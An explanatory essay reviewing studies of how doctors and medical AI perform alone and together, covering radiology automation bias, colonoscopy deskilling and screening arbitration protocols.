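For airspace opacity, a whitish patch in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than about $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists could combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI. Hospitals would need a deferral rule, which sends each case to the AI or to a human, and such rules have their own problems.

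CheXpert is old and had no access to the clinical history. A current system that also reads the history would probably reduce the radiologists' advantage, making the AI alone the better choice in more cases. Better training for radiologists might shift some of those cases back to the radiologist and AI working together. The radiologists saw only 50 example cases with the AI's output before they began, far fewer than in months of daily use, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI.

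### How often the pair beats the better partner

The same pattern appears well beyond radiology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combination scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone.

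The same data could therefore show a hospital that AI helps its doctors but that its doctors don't help the AI. Whether the doctors help the AI matters more when the supervisor is the weaker party. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better than the human, but beat both by 0.46 when the human was better.

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Because each review is either fake or genuine, the drop from 73% to 69%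 means that, for every 100 reviews, people wrongly departed from the AI's answer four more times than they rightly did.

These experiments mostly predate capable chatbots, but a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found much the same for generative AI. It used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans and AI together beat humans alone by 0.53 and trailed the better of the two by 0.35. This larger deficit is less certain than the number of results suggests, because only 171 of them, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the deficit shrinks to 0.20.

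Both analyses average over very different tasks and people, from doctors to online gig workers. In over 95% of the systems in the earlier analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The results are therefore strong evidence against that arrangement when the AI is better, but much weaker evidence about other arrangements. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory but consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' advice that radiologists and AI should work separately rather than together.

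### The claim that human correction makes care worse

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI at medicine's cognitive tasks. These tasks are taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They write that keeping humans in the loop to correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready to do some of these tasks autonomously, perhaps many, by 2030.

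Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which included at least 20 medical experiments, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. As explanations, it suggests algorithm aversion, which is people's tendency to override a machine's advice even when they know it is more accurate, and the loss of skill that may follow from relying on AI. It also compares medicine to chess, where teams of humans and computers could once beat computers alone but no longer could by 2017.

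Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which offers primary care through AI, and his son Neal Khosla runs Curai. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Ezekiel Emanuel, the lead author and a bioethicist, is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare. It also notes that the essay is an opinion piece, although *JAMA*'s press release called it a "peer-reviewed study". These interests are a reason to check how the authors selected their evidence, but they don't weaken the meta-analysis, which other researchers carried out.

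The physician Sumant Ranji objects that much of the essay's evidence comes from simulated patients, and that it measures steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, instead of what happens to the patient. He compares this with decades of efforts to improve hospital quality, which often raised scores on measurable steps without improving care. He gives the Kenyan clinic trial as an example from AI. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is simulated.

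Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* predicts that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI, conceded that AI will often do better when it is given well-chosen facts, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way". But he doubted whether AI can get those facts from patients, who often don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it read a written summary.

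*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms, so a patient's worst headache ever could reach the AI as just a bad one. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients, with access to the AI's recommendations, and made worse recommendations. This study is a good answer to the complaint that all the evidence is simulated, but it doesn't answer Ranji's other point, because it compares recommendations rather than patients' health.

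Other critics say accuracy is the wrong test. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that "medicine is not a collection of tasks", and he told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue more specifically in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) that even if AI diagnoses better, clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome.

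The formula that weights misses and false alarms differently shows why the patient's circumstances matter. An AI may estimate *p*, the probability of disease, better than any doctor, but the decision also depends on how bad each error would be for this patient. A frail man of 90 might reasonably decline a biopsy that a woman of 50 would want at the same probability of cancer. A doctor who departs from the AI's recommendation for that reason needs to know what her patient wants, but she doesn't need to be the better diagnostician. An AI could in principle ask the patient too.

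Emanuel and colleagues are probably right about a doctor who reviews every case, sees the AI's answer and can change it whenever she disagrees, provided the AI is better at that task. Their conclusion about human correction in general goes further than the evidence. In the worked example, the AI alone makes 50 errors, and the expert knows the right answer in most of those cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists beat the AI on X-rays where its predictions were uncertain, even though most of the radiologists were worse overall. A doctor could improve on a better system if she changed its answers only in cases like these, or when she had facts the system never received.

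## What does working with AI do to an expert's judgement?

In the worked example of 1,000 cases, the expert knew the right answer to 42.5 of the AI's 50 errors. That figure holds only if seeing the AI's answer doesn't change how she reads a case, and experiments suggest that it does. When the AI is wrong, radiologists and physicians who have seen its answer misjudge some cases they would otherwise have got right, so their check catches fewer of its errors.

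Automation bias takes two forms. A radiologist can act on wrong advice, for instance by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. She can also miss a cancer because the software marked nothing. She can often dismiss a false mark at a glance because it shows her where to look, but to find a cancer the software missed, she has to check the whole image.

An expert who never overrules a more accurate system repeats all its errors but still does better than she would alone, so following a wrong answer doesn't prove that she is biased. The useful comparison is with how she would have done without the advice, but some of the best-known experiments lack that comparison.

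### Acting on wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

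| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong advice. But nobody read these mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 70% alone, for example, wrong advice lowered their score by about 25 points rather than 37.

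*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the software had flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experience protects against false flags, but it fits Dratsch's finding that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

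One proposed mechanism is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees becomes the starting point for their own. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, suggest that physicians who see a diagnosis then look for features that fit it. They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for others. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses much worse under either label.

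The 138 radiologists in the experiment rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. A radiologist who says she distrusts the software may be no better protected from its errors. About 28% of the radiologists rejected all the inaccurate advice they received, and another 28% got every such case wrong. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but experience did not predict who would be misled by bad advice.

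### Missing what the software did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the other form of the bias. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI program that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

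On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Because the same people read the same images both times, this comes closer than Dratsch's experiment to measuring how much worse readers do when the AI fails to flag a cancer. If the expert in the worked example lost the same share of her correct answers, she could fix about 23 of the AI's errors, down from 42.5.

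The loss applies only to cancers the AI misses, so its overall importance depends on how many there are. If an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, then at these rates readers would find about four of those ten instead of seven. To make up for this, the AI would have to help them find three more among the other 90. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that sensitivity in the Swedish MASAI trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, so the gains there must have outweighed any such loss.

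Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced searching. On those cases, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.47 times per second without the AI and 0.44 times with it, a drop of about 6%. Sensitivity fell by almost half, so reduced searching probably explains only part of the effect. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

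On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers recalled fewer women when they saw the marks than when they read unaided, which raised their specificity from 21% to 39%. The AI's scores for the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when unaided. When they saw the AI's three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10, only two marked one.

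Sensitivity would also have fallen and specificity risen if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. All of them read unaided first, so the experiment can't fully separate the AI's influence from such a general shift. The eye tracking is evidence against a general shift, because the readers' search changed only on cases where the AI was wrong.

AI also helps experts by reducing how much they search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes Jessie Gommers and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment with 12 screening radiologists. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Gommers sees this as a way to improve screening. It does help when the cancer is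 in the flagged area, but a radiologist who looks less at the rest of the breast is less likely to find a cancer there.

Workload could add to the problem. Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. A radiologist who is behind schedule can most easily save time on the unmarked ones, but those are also where she would have to catch what the AI missed. None of these experiments varied the readers' workload, so this explanation is mostly untested.

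Trust based on the software's past performance is perhaps the hardest cause of automation bias to remove. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced colleagues who are used to good performance might overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

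### Do heatmaps help?

A common proposal is to show the expert why the software reached its answer. For images, this usually means a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested heatmaps.

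Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography exams three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. For 60 of the exams, the researchers secretly moved the AI's recommendation up or down by one category. In half of the resulting 360 readings, the radiologists saw the AI's answer before making their own assessment, and they followed the wrong answer in 65 of those 180 readings (36.1%). In the other half, they assessed the exam first but still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of readings.

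With heatmaps, those rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. The least experienced pair of radiologists gained the most, as their first rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. On the exams the researchers had not altered, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. If these figures held in a clinic, AI with heatmaps would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI made this kind of error in fewer than about 18% of cases.

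The heatmap readings always came last, however, so familiarity with the exams could account for some of the improvement. A bigger problem is that the researchers created the errors by altering the recommendation but apparently not the heatmap, which would still have reflected the AI's original analysis. A radiologist could therefore notice the mismatch. When an AI makes its own mistake, the recommendation and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

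Sánchez notes that explanations of this kind only approximate what the model computed, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane writes that a heatmap shows "where, not why", and that a radiologist should treat it as a reason to look again and never as reassurance. A heatmap would be of little use for a cancer the AI had overlooked, since its colours would probably mark other areas.

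### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

Training is the other obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of them received the suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

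Blinded graders scored each physician's reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received the unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those who received the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably larger than these average differences suggest.

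Use of the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between physicians offered good advice and those offered bad advice. They don't show how far bad advice pulled physicians below their unaided level.

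One objection is that any false information would produce the same result. A physician who reads a wrong laboratory value or a misleading referral letter will also reason worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports this objection, since wrong advice did the same damage when physicians thought it came from a colleague. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) also supports it, having found that radiologists can overlook breast cancers when they have earlier diagnostic information to anchor on.

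The objection is probably right about the cause, but a supervisor is supposed to notice when the AI's output is false, and these physicians often did not. If so, the AI should be compared with the colleagues whose advice physicians already take, who also make mistakes. An AI that is wrong less often than those colleagues could leave physicians better off even if they believe it just as readily.

The same research group has since tried warning physicians by showing them an accuracy rating for each of the AI's answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and those who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher. Wrong advice therefore did not always sway physicians to the same degree.

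There is less evidence from real clinics, and it points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA prepared patients' cases for specialists. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. The paper concludes that the doctors were not simply copying the AI. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot usually agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

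### When errors are rare

All these experiments included far more AI errors than a hospital would accept. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, as did Pesapane's team, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases for one group. Taib and colleagues used a real AI but chose cases so that it missed a cancer in 23% of them. The researchers needed many errors to measure their effect because each reader saw at most 200 cases, and only six in Qazi's trial.

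*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* estimates error rates in actual screening by pooling retrospective studies published between 2019 and 2022, which covered 447,676 exams. When the AI program Transpara was set to flag only the most suspicious exams, it missed a cancer in 0.12% of exams and raised a false alarm in 10.8%. At a much more sensitive setting, it missed a cancer in only 0.02% but raised a false alarm in 72%. Several newer versions of the software have been released since.

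False alarms are therefore common in real screening, so radiologists get regular practice at dismissing them, but they rarely see a cancer that the AI has missed. At a rate of 0.12%, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about six, compared with 14 among the 60 mammograms in Taib's experiment. If she missed one too, she would get no prompt feedback.

The experiments may exaggerate the problem or understate it. Their participants knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, and Taib's readers had little experience with AI, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But radiologists find a larger share of the cancers in a test set full of them than in ordinary screening mammograms, and a reader who notices several errors in an hour has good reason to distrust the software. In a clinic, she may agree with hundreds of correct all-clears in a row, and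 each one makes the next seem less worth checking.

Improving the AI can thus make its remaining errors harder for a person to catch. Patients may still be better off, because fewer errors reach the radiologist. If an AI's misses fell from ten to two per 10,000 exams and the radiologist's chance of catching each one fell from 70% to 40%, the cancers missed by both would still drop from three to about one. But she would now catch less than one cancer missed by the AI per 10,000 exams, instead of seven. The experiments support the claim that wrong advice misleads experts, but they give no reliable estimate of how many missed cancers or wrong diagnoses this causes in practice.

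Pesapane points out that a radiologist can tell when she is tired but can't detect automation bias in herself. He advises residents to write a line whenever they disagree with the model. After a year, the notes would show where the software tends to fail in their department. They would not show the cancers that both the resident and the model missed, which only later follow-up can reveal.

### Losing skill over months

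An expert who works with AI every day may also become worse at doing the task without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around suspected growths on the live video. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

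*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. It compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

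This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have changed between the two periods. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction may also have differed from the earlier ones. The result held after adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, which rules out some of these explanations but not a change in workload or in the reasons for the examination. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there are several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

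Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI drawing a box around anything important. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a "negative effect on endoscopist behaviour" in the conclusion quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. A change in habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

In the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more, rather than counting adenomas.

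| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Afterwards, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI fell by 31%. The Norwegian trial was large enough to make a lasting loss of that size unlikely. For its experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. However, the comparison is inexact because one study measured adenomas and the other polyps, and a small loss remains possible.

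The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

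The Polish measurement is more relevant to a doctor who supervises AI, because she keeps using the AI. A recovery after the hospital removes the software wouldn't help her catch its errors in the meantime. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which, after AI was introduced, doctors maintained their detection rates when working without it, and those who started with high rates continued to improve. But doctors may improve over three years through practice alone, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

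Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly test their doctors without AI. This could work for a department but hardly for an individual. A hospital would need roughly 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after to reliably detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. In the Norwegian trial, most doctors performed about 100 per phase. Six found fewer polyps at the end than at the start and five found more, but these individual changes mean little because two samples of 100 can easily differ by six or seven percentage points by chance.

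### Trainees who start with AI

A trainee who relies on AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced doctor risks losing. Wrong advice also misleads trainees most, judging by the experiments of Dratsch, Pesapane and the aneurysm researchers. If a trainee learns to read mammograms with an AI that is already better than her teachers, she may end up supervising it without ever having had to find a cancer unaided.

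The little available evidence again comes from colonoscopy, and it is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with detection software to endoscopists trained conventionally. The software-trained group did better in their later independent colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. The Norwegian trial's results for inexperienced doctors don't settle the question, because each of those doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

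Colonoscopy may also be an unusually good setting for learning from AI. When the software draws a box around a polyp, the trainee can learn what to look for by seeing the polyp on the screen, removing it, and later reading the pathologist's report. A trainee who agrees with an AI that a mammogram is clear gets no such feedback, and if both are wrong, she may never find out. Sánchez proposes randomly choosing which residency programmes give trainees early access to AI, then testing trainees from all the programmes on difficult cases without it.

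## What should happen when the expert and the AI disagree?

A hospital can try to limit the AI's influence on an expert's judgement by choosing when she sees its answer and who decides if she disagrees with it. It has four main options:

| Protocol | How it starts | What follows | How a disagreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI analyses the case | The expert reads it with the AI's answer in view | The expert decides |
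| AI second | The expert records her own answer | She then sees the AI's answer | She keeps her answer or changes it |
| Independent second reader | Expert and AI read separately | The hospital compares their answers | A third reader or a panel decides |
| Safety net | The experts complete their normal reading | The hospital looks for cases that they cleared and the AI flagged | The experts or a panel review those cases again |

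Screening programmes call it arbitration when a third reader or a panel settles the disagreement. The hospital must decide whether to tell the arbitrators which reader was the AI.

A safety net can only add recalls. It may catch a cancer the readers missed, as in the German PRAIM screening study, but it can't spare a healthy woman a recall they have already ordered. An independent second reader can do both, but it produces many more disagreements for someone to settle.

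### Who should answer first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and AI-second diagnosis. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. For either group, the system could also produce a table showing where physician and AI agreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

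Blinded graders gave the AI-first group an average of 85% and the AI-second group 82%. Before seeing the AI's answers, the AI-second group had averaged 75%. The 3-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group.

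Order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these parts (1.1 to 16). Physicians who answered first still gained from the AI's second opinion, which raised their scores on these parts in 52 of 146 cases and lowered them in 12.

These results seem to favour showing the AI's answer first, but the AI was more accurate than the physicians, and Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in its answers. Under those conditions, anything that moves physicians closer to the AI's answers will tend to raise their scores, even if it makes them worse at catching its mistakes. Pesapane's mammography experiment did include planted errors, and radiologists accepted them almost as often after committing to an answer as when they saw the AI's answer first, which suggests that committing first protects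 experts less than one might hope.

The trial also found that the AI can anchor on the physician's answers. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a matched sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The system had instructions to disregard the physician's answers. A second opinion that partly copies the first is less useful, and the physician may take the agreement as confirmation.

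A simple fix is for the hospital to run the AI on the case alone, store its answer, and release it once the physician has committed to hers. This would still take physicians longer. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the AI-second group averaged 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. Six of the 43 didn't follow the instructions on every case, and some skipped writing their own answer into the system. Busy doctors in a clinic would have more reason to skip that step.

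I expect the main benefit of answering first to come later, when the hospital reviews its results. If the expert never records an unaided answer, nobody can tell whether she improved on the AI or her own skill is declining.

### When only the AI raises the alarm

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and a commercial AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an exam, radiologists held a consensus discussion and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, later compared the decisions according to who had raised the flag. The last column here divides the cancers found by the number of flagged exams:

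| Who flagged the exam | Exams | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flagged exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22% of recalls) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

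The panel recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged their exams as when only one radiologist had. Yet the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often, in 1.0% of flagged exams against 0.5%. The twofold difference is a rough estimate because it rests on only 28 cancers.

The table can't show how many cancers, if any, the AI correctly flagged and the panel dismissed. The panel sent home 1,800 of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and any cancers among them wouldn't appear in these figures. If 1% of those women had cancer, the panel missed 18 cases, almost as many as it found, while a rate of 0.1% would mean it missed about two. Either number is compatible with the 22% positive predictive value, which describes only the women whom the panel recalled. A panel that recalls only the most obvious cases will have a high positive predictive value however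 many cancers it misses.

According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They plan to count the interval cancers once enough time has passed, and they note that the AI may have flagged signs that were harder for a radiologist to see.

That explanation works less well for exams with two flags, because at least one radiologist had seen something suspicious in each of them. The panel recalled 57% of the women flagged by two radiologists and 39% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, although the second group yielded almost seven times as many cancers per exam. Missed cancers are unlikely to explain that difference in yield, since the panel would have had to overlook about 50 among the 269 women it dismissed after two radiologists had flagged them. The panel seems to have treated a second radiologist's agreement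 as stronger evidence than the AI's, although it was much weaker.

### Arbitration with three years of follow-up

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers that arbitrators dismissed. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two centres in the English screening programme and replaced the original second reader with Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the cases that each centre's rules sent to arbitration. The researchers identified the dismissed cancers from diagnoses the women had received within 39 months.

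The pairs overruled the AI's recall for 93 women who had cancer by that standard and 2,307 who did not, so they were right in 96% of these cases. This is far above the break-even point of one half, but that break-even point applies only if both kinds of error are equally bad. The pairs dismissed one woman with cancer for every 25 healthy women they spared a recall, and a delayed diagnosis could well do more harm than 25 unneeded recalls.

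However, the 93 cases overstate what a recall could have achieved. Doctors had found 13 of the cancers at the original screen, while 28 appeared between screens and 52 at the next screen, about three years later. Some may have been too small to confirm at the time. The AI had also marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women for whom the researchers knew the location of the cancer. An arbitrator who finds nothing in the marked area has judged the mark correctly, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere in the breast. The AI had correctly marked at least one cancer in the other 48 women. Counting only those 48, the pairs spared nearly 50 healthy women a recall for each woman with cancer they dismissed.

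Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers when the AI was the second reader, compared with 15.4% when both readers were human. After arbitration, those figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. The final decisions with AI were about as accurate as those with two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. The sensitivities look low because they include cancers that surfaced up to three years later.

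The AI's display probably made its correct flags easier to dismiss. It drew boxes on the image without scoring them, and exams with wrongly dismissed cancers averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all exams with cancer. Earlier mammograms also influenced the pairs, who had them for 75.3% of the wrongly dismissed cancers but only 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI group. The software had no access to these earlier images. A reader who sees that a mark looks the same as it did three years ago has good reason to think it harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look much the same over that time.

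An AI second reader also gives arbitrators more work. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrated cases rose from 891 to 2,158. Total reading time there still fell by an estimated 36%, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same software, estimates that arbitration readings would rise by 60.3% and total reader time would fall by 32.1%. Some of the time saved on routine reading therefore goes to the hardest cases, and the panel that handles them determines whether patients benefit from the AI's extra sensitivity. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, report that the AI alone flagged 25% of the interval cancers that two human readers had missed.

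### A safety net after double reading

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a safety net in live screening in north-east Scotland. Two human readers, and a third if they disagreed, made their decisions on 10,889 women without seeing the AI's results. The AI had flagged 1,345 of the women whom they cleared. Two or three senior readers then reviewed each of those exams with the AI's marks in view, recalled 55 women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers.

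These proportions are close to those for AI-only flags in ScreenTrustCAD, where the panel recalled 4.6% of the women and 22% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 20% in Scotland. The software and the country were different, so the Swedish panel's reluctance to act on the AI's flags was probably not unique to that setting. The reluctance may even be appropriate, since the Scottish reviewers found only one cancer for about every 122 flags, although they dismissed most flags quickly and spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the exams.

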